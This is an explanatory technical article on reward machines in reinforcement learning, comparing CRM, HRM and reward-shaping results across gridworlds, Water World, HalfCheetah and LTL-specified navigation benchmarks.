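# Reward machines beyond gridworlds: the evidence from continuous control, robotics and partially observable tasks

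## What a reward machine is and what changes outside a gridworld

A reward machine is a small finite automaton that specifies the reward in a reinforcement learning task. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The reward usually comes from code that the agent can query but not inspect. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) pointed out that somebody has to write that code anyway, and proposed writing it as an automaton whose structure the learning algorithm can exploit. Two of their three test domains were toy grids, and the idea is still usually tested on them.

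The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of the discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier.

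Q-learning, the algorithm behind most of what follows, keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′). If a table stores a separate estimate for each state and action, and the agent keeps visiting every pair, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy.

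### The automaton and its input

"Fetch coffee, then take it to the office" does not fit this setting as it stands, because the reward for entering the office depends on where the agent has been. A reward machine supplies the missing record. It works over a set P of propositions, which are true-or-false statements about the environment such as "the agent is at the office". Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

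- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the one in which each episode starts.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. It is empty for tasks that go on for ever.
- δᵤ, the transition function, takes the current machine state and the set of propositions that are true now, and returns the next machine state.
- δᵣ, the reward function, assigns to each machine state an ordinary reward function over s, a and s′.

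In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ takes the machine state and the true propositions and returns a number. Most published examples have this form, and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) defines reward machines this way. The fuller version matters when the reward also depends on physical details, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints.

The automaton takes only sets of propositions as input. The labelling function L produces these from the raw environment by mapping each transition (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions that hold there. In practice, L is a collection of event detectors, which may be lines of code, sensors or trained networks, and each detector computes one or more propositions.

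The usual example is Office World, a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high in which the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right. Some cells are marked as a coffee machine, the mail, the office, a decoration, or one of four locations, A to D. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell, delivers it by stepping on the office, and breaks a decoration by stepping on it. The reward machine for "deliver coffee without breaking anything" has two working states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee in hand). The proposition "coffee" moves the machine from u₀ to u₁ with reward 0, and "office" moves it from u₁ to a terminal state with reward 1. A decoration ends the episode from either state with reward 0, and any other input leaves the state unchanged and gives reward 0.

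*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives a short path through the grid that completes the task. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), with the machine in state u₀.

| Move | New cell | True propositions | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
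| down | (4, 4) | office | u₁ → terminal | 1 |

An agent that starts at (4, 6) and walks straight down, without the detour, makes the same last move from (4, 5) to (4, 4) but gets 0 instead of 1. No function of cell, action and next cell can return both values for that move, so the reward is non-Markovian in the grid. The conflict disappears over pairs of environment state and machine state, because the move gives a reward of 1 from ((4, 5), u₁) and 0 from ((4, 5), u₀). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. The policy therefore becomes π(a | s, u).

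A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Larger machines can express any reward that depends on the history through a finite set of regular expressions, which covers sequences, loops, alternatives and "never do this" constraints. They cannot express rewards that require unbounded counting, or rewards that are themselves random, since δᵣ returns fixed values. The stochastic variant just mentioned was designed to handle random rewards.

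### Four ways to learn with a known machine

Suppose that the machine and the labelling function are both available. The cross-product baseline simply treats the pair (s, u) as the state and runs an ordinary algorithm on it. With Q-learning the update is

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a) ],

where u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). It inherits whatever convergence guarantee the underlying algorithm has, and it suffices when the agent stumbles on the reward often enough by itself. Apart from tracking u, though, it makes no use of the automaton.

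Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) rests on the observation that the agent can compute what any step would have meant at any other stage of the task. After a real transition from s to s′, it learns from one experience for every machine state ū in U:

⟨s, ū, a, δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′), s′, δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′))⟩.

If the agent enters the office before it has found any coffee, the baseline learns only that this step earns no reward in u₀. CRM also replays the step as if the machine had been in u₁, where the reward is 1, so the agent starts learning the way to the office before it has ever picked up coffee. Tabular CRM still converges to an optimal policy, because the replay changes the machine state but not the environment's dynamics. (The 2018 paper's algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines or QRM, keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and makes identical updates in the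 tabular case.) CRM should help when behaviour useful at one stage happens by chance during another.

That condition is easier to meet in Office World than on a robot. The grid state doesn't include whether the agent is carrying coffee, so a given cell can occur with either u₀ or u₁. A robot's physical state may already include whether the gripper holds the block, and then a replay "as if the block were in hand" describes a situation that cannot occur in that state. The resulting update is still valid, but it may teach the agent little.

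Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task along the edges of the automaton. For each pair of connected machine states ⟨u, v⟩ it learns a separate policy, called an option, which starts in u and stops when the machine leaves u or the episode ends. The option's training reward is

δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + r⁺ if the step takes the machine to v, and δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + r⁻ if it takes the machine to some other new state,

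with the usual reward alone otherwise. In the grid experiments Toro Icarte and colleagues set r⁺ to 1 and r⁻ to 0. A chooser above the options learns which one to start, using the machine's own reward. For a task with both coffee and mail to deliver, this lets the agent fetch whichever is nearer first.

The weakness of HRM is that it optimizes each stage separately. The option for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when using one slightly farther away would make the total route to the office shorter, and more training does not correct this. HRM should therefore help when the reward is very sparse and finishing each stage as quickly as possible is close to optimal for the whole task.

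Potential-based reward shaping leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes the reward. For any potential function Φ over states, the agent receives

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(state),

and the set of optimal policies stays the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from a simple machine by treating the automaton as a tiny decision problem of its own, in which the agent can pick any set of propositions at will. They solve that problem by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value until nothing changes, and set Φ to minus the value. For the coffee task at γ = 0.9 the values are 0.9 in u₀ and 1 in u₁, so the potentials are −0.9 and −1, with 0 at the end. A step that leaves the machine in u₀ now earns 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, and a step that leaves it in u₁ earns 0.1. Being further along pays slightly more.

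This shaping cannot change which policy is best, because the extra terms add up to the same total along any path. For example, breaking a decoration from u₀ now gives a reward of 0.9, but staying in u₀ forever also gives 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Shaping can still change how fast the agent finds the best policy. It should help when stages are short and the only real reward comes at the end. Within a stage the potential is constant, so the agent gets no information about which direction to walk.

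### Office World and Craft World

The four standard tasks in Office World are delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) introduced the larger Craft World, a flat, discrete world based on the video game Minecraft, where the agent gathers wood, grass and iron and takes them to places such as a workbench or a factory. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) uses a version with a 39 by 39 grid and no walls. Each of the three materials occupies five cells, each of the five tools or workstations occupies two, and no two items share a cell. The ten tasks range from making a plank (wood, then toolshed), which needs an automaton with three states, to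 getting a gem, which needs one with eight.

On these grids, the methods behave much as their design suggests. Over 60 runs in Office World, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping sped up CRM and the baseline but hurt HRM, for reasons the researchers could not determine. In Craft World, where reward is rarer, CRM and HRM beat the baseline by a much wider margin, and the researchers call Q-learning alone hopeless there.

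Several features of gridworlds make such results easier to obtain. The state spaces are tiny. A full Q-table for the coffee task has 108 cells × 2 machine states × 4 actions, or 864 entries, and even the gem task needs only about 43,000. An agent can therefore visit every entry many times, as the convergence proof requires. Events correspond to cells, so the labelling function is a lookup from coordinates to symbols and is never wrong. Runs are also short. On one processor core, a single-task run in Office World took about 2.5 seconds for the baseline, 12 for CRM and 16 for HRM.

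Grid worlds can be hard for learning agents. *GriddlyJS* (2022) points out that the dungeon game NetHack and the survival game Crafter are both grid worlds, and that learning agents at the time still did worse than hand-written bots at NetHack and worse than human players at Crafter. In Office World and Craft World, however, events are not difficult to perceive. These environments test whether an algorithm can benefit from structure it has already been given, which is a fair but narrow question.

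### What each step away from the grid breaks

When positions and velocities are real numbers, the agent never sees the same state twice, so a neural network has to estimate q(s, u, a) instead of a table. The convergence guarantee no longer holds, since a deep Q-network (DQN) may settle on a suboptimal policy. CRM and QRM are also no longer equivalent, because one large network shared across machine states learns differently from several small ones. Several events can be true at once, whereas a Craft World cell yields at most one. In Water World, a box of moving coloured balls, "red" is true whenever the agent's ball overlaps a red one, and it can overlap balls of other colours at the same time.

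Continuous actions make the term maxₐ′ q(s′, a′) hard to compute. A gridworld agent can easily compare four compass moves, but the possible forces on a robot's joints form an infinite set, which a DQN cannot represent because it has one output per action. The usual remedy is an actor-critic method such as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), in which a second network, the actor, proposes the action and the Q-network only evaluates it. CRM carries over easily because it only adds experiences to the pool from which the networks learn. Toro Icarte and colleagues did not see how to combine QRM with DDPG and left QRM out of their continuous-control tests.

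Camera images make it harder both to choose actions and to label events. In *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, Camacho, Varley and colleagues observe that the right action for a robot arm often depends on a few pixels, and that on some such tasks DQN's values fail to separate good actions from bad ones. Labelling is harder because no lookup table maps pixels to an event such as "a pedestrian is crossing", an example from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A detector has to estimate whether the event is happening, and it will sometimes be wrong. Because each machine state depends on the one before, a single false reading can spoil the rest of the episode. If a detector reports coffee where there is none, for example, the agent's record of the machine state moves to u₁, and the agent walks to the office without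 coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect detectors, but conceded that this is unrealistic for many real problems.

Hidden information is a more fundamental change, because the agent can no longer observe the pair (s, u). Li and colleagues show that a task with an unobserved labelling function is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process over S × U, where the true state includes the machine state and the agent has only its observations. They also prove that if the agent sees the full environment state, withholding the true labels does not change the best behaviour, because labels are a function of states and actions and the agent's own history already determines them. If part of the state is hidden, a correct label can give information about the hidden part, so withholding it can change the best behaviour. For the same reason, a machine can be more useful here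 than on a fully observable grid. The 2018 paper already suggested that under partial observability the automaton could serve the agent as a small memory, as well as defining the reward.

### Who supplies the structure

Reward machine methods need four things to be supplied before they can run, and studies differ widely in which of these they assume are given.

| Ingredient | In the coffee task | Possible sources |
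|---|---|---|
| Propositions | "coffee", "office", "decoration" | engineer; language model; the agent's experience |
| Event detectors | lookup from cell to symbol | engineer's code or sensors; networks trained on experience or demonstrations; pretrained models |
| Graph | u₀, u₁, the end, and the edges between them | engineer, directly or through a logical formula; the agent's experience; demonstrations; pairwise preferences; language model |
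| Rewards | 1 on delivery, otherwise 0 | engineer; demonstrations; pairwise preferences; language model |

In the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, an engineer supplied all four. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had the agent learn one of them, the graph, from experience. The agent starts without a graph, records the events it observes, and calls a logic-based learner whenever the current automaton misclassifies an episode. The learner then returns the smallest automaton that fits every recorded counterexample. The engineer still supplied the propositions and detectors. Even with that help, the search took from 0.2 seconds for the plank task to more than 6,000 seconds for the gem task, on which the learner also ran out of time in nine runs.

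When a paper reports that its agent learned a reward machine, the agent has usually learned only the graph, using events that someone else defined and a detector that made no errors. Parac and colleagues note that most such methods assume a perfect labelling function and learn incorrect machines when there are detection errors.

Methods that need less help from an engineer have so far mostly been tested on small grids. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) learns the machine together with beliefs about uncertain labels. It needed a median of more than 1.2 million training steps to converge in a Craft World reduced to 12 by 9 cells and five propositions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) gives the algorithm no cell labels, and its grid-world experiments use sixteen cells.

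Rewards are the easiest part of a reward machine to overlook because in many tasks the only reward is a 1 at the end, but they can be more complex. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a user could draw the graph and use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert behaviour, to fill in the rewards for each machine state. In *ARM-FM* (2025), a language model writes the machine, and a second prompt has a model check the draft for missing penalties and for reward sizes that would let an agent score without doing the task. An engineer writing a machine by hand can make the same mistakes. Writing a reward as an automaton makes a long task easier to specify, but the agent will still optimise the rewards as written, even if the designer forgot to penalise a bad outcome.

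## Simulated control benchmarks with machines written by hand: Water World and HalfCheetah

Water World and HalfCheetah have real-valued positions and velocities instead of grid cells. As in Office World, an engineer supplies the whole machine and its event detectors, and the agent learns only how to act. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues used three domains, of which only Water World was continuous. In a longer 2022 article, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM, HRM and automated shaping on Water World and added HalfCheetah, where the actions are also continuous. They call the HalfCheetah experiments the first known results on continuous control for reward machines.

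### Touching balls in order

Water World is a two-dimensional box in which balls of six colours drift at constant speed and bounce off the walls. The agent is a white ball, and each action increases its velocity in one of four directions. The ten tasks require the agent to touch coloured balls in a given order.

| Tasks | What the agent must do |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | touch one colour, then another: red then green, blue then cyan, or magenta then yellow |
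| 4 to 6 | complete two of those pairs, in any order |
| 7 | complete all three pairs, in any order |
| 8 | touch red, green, blue and also cyan, magenta, yellow; either series may come first |
| 9 and 10 | touch three colours in strict order, and fail on touching any other colour |

The longer tasks need much bigger machines than the coffee task. A machine for task 7 has to track three pairs, each of which may be untouched, half done or done, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

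The learner was Double DQN, a variant of DQN that uses one network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, because plain DQN tends to overestimate action values. In one experiment a single policy had to learn all ten tasks, and in the other the agent practised only task 10 (red, green, blue, in strict order). Each method ran on ten randomly generated maps, with two trials per map.

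CRM did best on the ten tasks together. HRM learned faster at the start but converged to worse policies, as it had in the gridworlds, and the cross-product baseline did worse than both. CRM also converged to better policies than the others when task 10 was the only task.

The Water World scores are relative to the best run that any method produced, so a high score doesn't mean that the policy was close to optimal. In Office World the researchers could compute the optimal policy and score every method against it, but in Water World they had no such reference. CRM also trained on more data per step. The baseline trained on 32 remembered experiences after each step, and CRM multiplied both that number and the size of the memory by the number of machine states. This is a natural way to use the extra experiences, and it is fair if environment steps are the main expense. But no baseline used equally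 large batches, so part of CRM's lead may come from more training and not from the counterfactual content of the replays.

CRM and QRM performed about equally well in the experiments, but CRM needed a much larger network to do so. QRM uses a separate network for each machine state, each with six layers of 64 units and about 20,000 weights between hidden layers. CRM's network had three layers of 1024 units and roughly 2.1 million such weights. The researchers still preferred CRM because it is far simpler to implement.

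### Running laps

HalfCheetah, a standard benchmark in the physics simulator MuJoCo, features a two-dimensional, cheetah-like robot with six joints. At every time step, the agent chooses how much force to apply to each joint. The robot moves along a line with marked points, and the propositions record which point it has reached. Toro Icarte and colleagues used DDPG as the underlying learner and averaged results over 20 runs for each of two tasks. HRM used DDPG for its options and a DQN to choose among them.

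In the lap task, the robot has 1000 time steps to go from A to B and back as often as it can. Each completed lap earns a reward of 1000, and every step incurs a small control penalty that grows with the square of the forces. The reward machine loops and has no terminal state. Because the penalty depends on the action, it is not a simple reward machine.

By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6. DDPG on its own, with the machine state as an extra input, was still no better than a random policy after 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation.

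The reward explains much of this failure. Before the first completed lap, the only signal is the control penalty, and the easiest way to avoid it is to apply no force. The robot would have to learn to run, reach one end, turn round and run back before anything in its experience favoured moving. CRM shortens that search. Suppose the machine moves from its first state to its second when the robot reaches B, and gives a reward of 1000 when the robot then returns to A. A robot that happens to cross A without having been to B earns nothing, but CRM also replays that step as if the machine were in its second state, where the step earns 1000. This gives the agent a reward to learn from long before it has run a lap.

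HRM also gets the robot moving, since its options collect a bonus whenever they reach a marker, but the robot overshoots them. CRM learns to brake before the marker because its update accounts for the way back. When the robot crosses B, CRM updates its estimate towards r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), where s′ includes the robot's speed and u′ is the machine state for the return to A. A robot that crosses B at full speed takes longer to return, so the value after the crossing is lower. HRM's option for reaching B ends at B, so its last update includes the reward and the bonus r⁺ but not the value of what follows, and the best option is the one that reaches B soonest. At both ends of every lap, the robot therefore sprints over the marker, takes a few more steps to slow down, and only then turns back.

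### Running in one direction

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed a second task to be ideal for HRM and difficult for CRM. The robot has to reach a distant point F as soon as possible. The machine is a chain of six states that advances as the robot passes B, C, D, E and F. The robot receives the reward of 1000 only for reaching F, and all other steps give only the control penalty.

HRM performed best, reaching F in fewer than 90 steps. CRM reached F in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable, though it still performed slightly better than DDPG alone.

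CRM loses its advantage here because its replays no longer create new rewards. A replayed step earns the reward of 1000 only if the robot reaches F during that step. The markers lie along a line, so a robot at F has already passed the other four, and the real machine is already in its last state. Replaying the step from that state repeats what actually happened. In the lap task, the robot could easily take a step that would have been rewarded in a different machine state, and CRM could learn from it.

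Both conditions favor HRM. Its options collect a bonus at each of the five markers, so the reward is much less sparse. Rushing to each marker does no harm, because a robot that reaches B at full speed is well placed to reach C. The best policies for the individual stages, followed in sequence, are therefore close to the best policy for the whole task.

The researchers built the chain task to fit their prediction, so the result confirms their explanation of the methods more than it ranks them. It is also weaker evidence for reward machines, because the task doesn't require memory. Its reward depends only on where the robot is, whereas in the lap task the same step across A earns a reward only if the robot has been to B. The machine in the chain task serves as a list of milestones, which an engineer could have written without an automaton.

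### Shaping stops helping

Automated reward shaping sped up the baseline and CRM in the gridworlds, but Toro Icarte and colleagues found no benefit in the continuous domains. When they trained on all ten Water World tasks, shaping made every method worse. The two HalfCheetah tasks are a poor test of shaping because the procedure for computing potentials covers only simple reward machines, and the machines for these tasks are not simple.

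Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that potential-based shaping rewards good and bad endings alike, because every terminal state must have the same potential. In Task 10, with γ = 0.9, the machine's three non-terminal states have potentials of −0.81, −0.9 and −1. An agent that immediately touches a wrong ball fails the task and receives 0.81. An agent that avoids every ball receives 0.081 per step, which also adds up to 0.81 after discounting. An agent that completes the task after fifty steps receives the same 0.81 plus 0.9⁵⁰ (about 0.005).

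A table can distinguish 0.81 from 0.815, but a neural network may not, because it first has to learn an offset that differs from stage to stage, and a small error in that offset is larger than the difference that matters. Without shaping, the gap is equally small, but almost all the values around it are close to zero. This is a possible explanation that nobody has tested here. It would also apply to tasks 1 to 8, where the weakness that Kwon and colleagues describe can't account for the harm because those tasks have no bad endings. Shaping can still help with continuous states, as Camacho and colleagues found on a robot arm.

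Kwon and colleagues give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They measure how far each automaton state is from completion and reward the agent for every reduction in that distance. Rewarding progress can mislead the agent, as their grid example shows. With γ = 0.9, collecting a nearby flag in 10 steps and then running out of time is worth 0.39, while collecting both flags in 20 steps is worth 0.34, so the agent would collect only one. To correct this, they check the success rate at intervals during training and, if it is too low, increase the reward for getting past the point where the agent is stuck. In the example, raising that reward by 100 increases the value of collecting both flags to 13.85 and leaves the value of collecting one at 0.39.

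They tested this on both continuous benchmarks, with ten trials per method, and it generally learned faster and completed the task more often than CRM, HRM and, in Water World, QRM. The lead was clearest when they made a task impossible to finish, for example by removing the blue balls from Water World, and scored the agents on the subgoals reached. In their main comparison, however, they ran the older methods with shaping, which had lowered every method's score in Water World, so the results are better evidence against shaping than against CRM.

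Miao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *ParMod*, also treat the failure of shaping in continuous domains as a main drawback of the 2022 methods. They group automaton states by average distance from completion and train one agent per group in parallel, with a reward reshaped to match the groups. Each agent begins its episodes from stored states in its own part of the task, so the agent for the last stage doesn't have to wait for the others to succeed. They report better performance than earlier methods. The method requires restarting the environment mid-task, which is easy in a simulator but much harder with a physical robot.

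### Running times

CRM and HRM learn more from each step but need extra computation. The table gives the average hours per run without shaping in the experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, on one Tesla P100 graphics processor. Shaping made little difference to these times.

| Task | Cross-product baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water World, task 10 only | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Water World, ten tasks | 3.1 | 23.4 | 37.1 |
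| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah, chain | 7.1 | 7.4 | 5.7 |

On a single Water World task, CRM took only about 10 per cent longer than the baseline, whereas in Craft World it took seven times as long (6.3 minutes against 0.9). This is largely because the tabular learner in Craft World makes its extra updates one after another, while the graphics processor used for Water World handles a larger batch in parallel. The slowdown returns with ten tasks, because each step generates an experience for every state of every task's machine.

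The article describes HRM as generally the slowest method, followed by CRM. That is true in Water World, but HRM was the fastest of the three methods on both HalfCheetah tasks. The article attributes the overhead to creating more experiences and training on larger batches, which doesn't explain why it would vanish in HalfCheetah. For the lap task, the comparison hardly matters, since plain DDPG would not have been worth using however fast it ran.

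### What the simulator hands over

Control is harder in these benchmarks than in gridworlds, but perception is about as easy. The code detects that the robot has reached B by comparing one coordinate with a fixed number, and detects a touch in Water World by checking whether two circles overlap. The simulator gives every position exactly, so the detectors are always correct, and an engineer can write them in a few lines.

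The experiments therefore measure how much sooner an agent learns when it has a correct machine and correct labels. On the lap task, the agent with CRM learned the task and the agent without it did not. The experiments don't show whether anyone could obtain the machine or the detectors for a task whose events are not thresholds on a known position. Even in Water World, the assumption of correct labels is easy to break. Parac and colleagues later broke it with noisy sensors, and kept a perfect handcrafted machine only as one of their baselines.

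HalfCheetah is also convenient for CRM because passing a marker changes nothing about the track, so a replay "as if the robot had not yet been to B" describes something that could happen. Many useful events do change the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives a grid example in which each box disappears when the agent collects it. Stepping on the empty cell no longer triggers the event, so a replay in a machine state where the box should still be there teaches the agent something false. CRM then has to leave out the machine states that the agent can no longer reach, and has fewer replays to learn from as the task advances.

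### Reruns with newer learners and longer tasks

By the time others took up these benchmarks, DDPG was no longer the strongest learner for continuous actions. In *Exploiting Reward Machines with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Domains*, Sun and Lespérance combined CRM with two of DDPG's successors, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3). SAC encourages exploration by rewarding the agent for varied actions as well as success. TD3 uses two value networks to reduce overestimation of future reward. Sun and Lespérance wrote six new tasks across two domains, including HalfCheetah. In one task, the robot must visit A, B, C, B, C and D in that order, and receives a reward of 1000 only at the end.

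SAC with CRM generally learned fastest and reached the best policies. DDPG with CRM was slower and earned less, but was more stable. HRM and TD3 with CRM generally trailed both. HRM's poor results fit the overshooting explanation, at least for the task just described, which has three changes of direction. The choice of underlying learner evidently matters a good deal, so the 9 laps in the original experiment are a result for CRM with DDPG, not the limit of what CRM can do.

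Sun and Lespérance also tried CRM with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, and it performed very poorly. PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns from actions its current policy has just taken. Experience replayed as if the agent had been in a different machine state doesn't meet that condition, and it is unclear how an on-policy method could use it. An engineer who trains a robot with PPO can still give the policy the machine state as input, but gets no counterfactual experience.

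Levina and colleagues ran both benchmarks again in 2025, with tasks whose parts the agent can complete in any order. Such tasks are difficult to handle with a reward machine because it needs a state for every subset of completed parts. A task with N parts therefore needs 2ᴺ states, and the agent has up to N! orders to explore. Their method, QCoRM, learns one policy per part rather than one per machine state. To choose among these policies, the agent uses a small table that estimates how many steps will remain after each choice, and it does the part with the lowest estimate next.

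Each method had ten runs of up to a million steps. In Water World, with Double DQN, the tasks were to touch two to five colours in any order and no others. QCoRM converged fastest, followed by CRM, HRM (which reached a worse policy) and the cross-product baseline, which these researchers label QRM. The older methods ranked in the same order as in 2022. In HalfCheetah, with TD3, the robot had to reach three or four points in any order. With three points, CRM learned faster than QCoRM at first, because QCoRM postpones some of its most informative updates until the episode ends. The baseline failed with three points, and only QCoRM succeeded with four.

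CRM failed at four points, but it might have got past them with a better learner. Levina and colleagues paired it with TD3, the combination that had trailed in Sun and Lespérance's tests, and did not try SAC. QCoRM also used TD3, so the comparison between the two methods is fair.

One of Levina and colleagues' additional tests supports the explanation of the lap task. QCoRM normally reduces the reward for finishing a stage when the whole episode takes longer than the best one so far. When they removed this correction and gave a fixed reward for each stage, the robot learned to reach the leftmost point without slowing down, and its overall route suffered. HRM had the same problem for the same reason in 2022, with a different learner. The overshoot comes from rewarding each stage separately, and a reward that accounts for the length of the whole episode can remove it.

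Computing time also grows with the machine. Running times for CRM and HRM rose exponentially with the number of unordered parts, and the largest tasks exceeded the 40-hour limit, while QCoRM's times rose linearly. An engineer writing the machine by hand faces the same growth, so Levina and colleagues let the user write a compact version that counts how many parts remain. For the box-collecting task, this version has two working states regardless of the number of boxes, and software expands it into the full machine. The engineer still has to list the parts and supply a detector for each.

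## Simulated navigation with tasks written in temporal logic

The engineer who wants an automaton does not have to draw it. Another option is to write the task as a logical formula and let software build the automaton. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe how propositions become true and false over time. Besides "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), it has operators for time, of which three matter here:

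- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q, "p until q": q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

A robot that must reach a yellow zone, then a green one, and never touch red has the task

F(yellow ∧ F green) ∧ G ¬red.

Software translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite automaton that takes infinite sequences as input. Four states are enough here if zones do not overlap. The automaton starts in q₀, moves to q₁ when the robot reaches yellow, and then moves to q₂ when it reaches green. If the robot touches red in any of these states, the automaton enters a failure state that it cannot leave. Only q₂ is an accepting state, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) turns acceptance into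 a reward by giving 1 at every step on which the automaton is in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

The word "never" makes this task endless, because a robot that has reached green could still touch red later. If the task should end at green, the formula is ¬red U (yellow ∧ (¬red U green)), and no later event leads out of q₂. Most of the tests below use finite tasks like this one, with training rewards of 1 for finishing and −1 for breaking a rule.

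Rewarding an agent for visiting accepting states can lead it to choose a policy with a lower chance of success. Jackermeier and Abate give an example with two policies. One always succeeds but visits an accepting state only on every second step. The other visits one on every step but fails 1 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.9 the first has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, and the second 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9, so the agent learns the riskier one. Discounting only the visits to accepting states, and not the steps between them, removes the problem, but then the agent has no incentive to reach those states quickly. Jackermeier and Abate kept ordinary discounting because they wanted fast policies.

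### A formula compared with a reward machine

The automaton records progress just as a reward machine does, but the engineer has less control over the rewards. In the HalfCheetah lap task, the machine charged for force at every step and paid for every lap. An LTL formula only separates successful histories from unsuccessful ones, and a fixed rule converts success into reward. It has no way to put a price on energy or to make one success worth twice another. LTL also cannot express some tasks that a small automaton handles easily, such as visiting green an even number of times before reaching blue. (Signal temporal logic, a relative that engineers use to specify gaits for walking robots, works with real-valued signals.)

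Temporal logic formulas are compact, and a program can generate thousands of them. Jackermeier and Abate give a grid task with 11 propositions whose automaton has 656 states, which would be impractical to draw by hand. But when a formula is translated into an automaton, the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case, and for some formulas it is too large to build.

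### One policy for many automata

The simplest design for a single fixed formula is to train a separate policy for each automaton state and let the current state determine which policy acts. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic* (2021) applies this modular approach, which resembles QRM, to robot motion. As in QRM, the value estimate for one stage can include the value of the next, so the agent can account for later stages. But each set of policies works for only one automaton. A new formula brings new states, for which the agent has no policies, and the 656-state automaton would need hundreds of them.

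The navigation studies test whether one policy can follow an automaton it has never trained on. In the first continuous-control tests of reward machines, the agent trained on the machine it would later use. Giving the policy the automaton's current state is no longer enough, because a label such as q₁ means something different in every automaton. The policy needs a description of the remaining task, and the methods differ mainly in how they describe it.

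### The coloured zones and LTL2Action

*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard benchmark, ZoneEnv, which is built on OpenAI's Safety Gym simulator. The environment is a walled plane with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. The robot, called Point, can steer and accelerate forwards or backwards. It receives data on its own motion and simulated lidar readings of its distances to the zones. The robot and zones start in random positions, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

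LTL2Action represents the task as a formula, and after every step a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to leave only what still has to happen. When the robot reaches yellow, ¬red U (yellow ∧ (¬red U green)) becomes ¬red U green. When it then reaches green, the formula becomes "true" and the robot receives a reward of 1. If it touches red before then, the formula becomes "false" and the reward is −1. A graph neural network takes the remaining formula as a tree of operators and propositions and encodes it for the policy. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that a policy given only the current state and the remaining formula can earn as much reward as one given the whole history.

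LTL2Action trained its agent with PPO on a new random formula in each episode. The "myopic" baseline was told only which propositions would advance or ruin the task at that moment. Another baseline had a recurrent network and the original formula, but no progression. In ZoneEnv, LTL2Action solved almost all tasks, while both baselines often ran out of time. The paper reports a curve of discounted return but no success rates.

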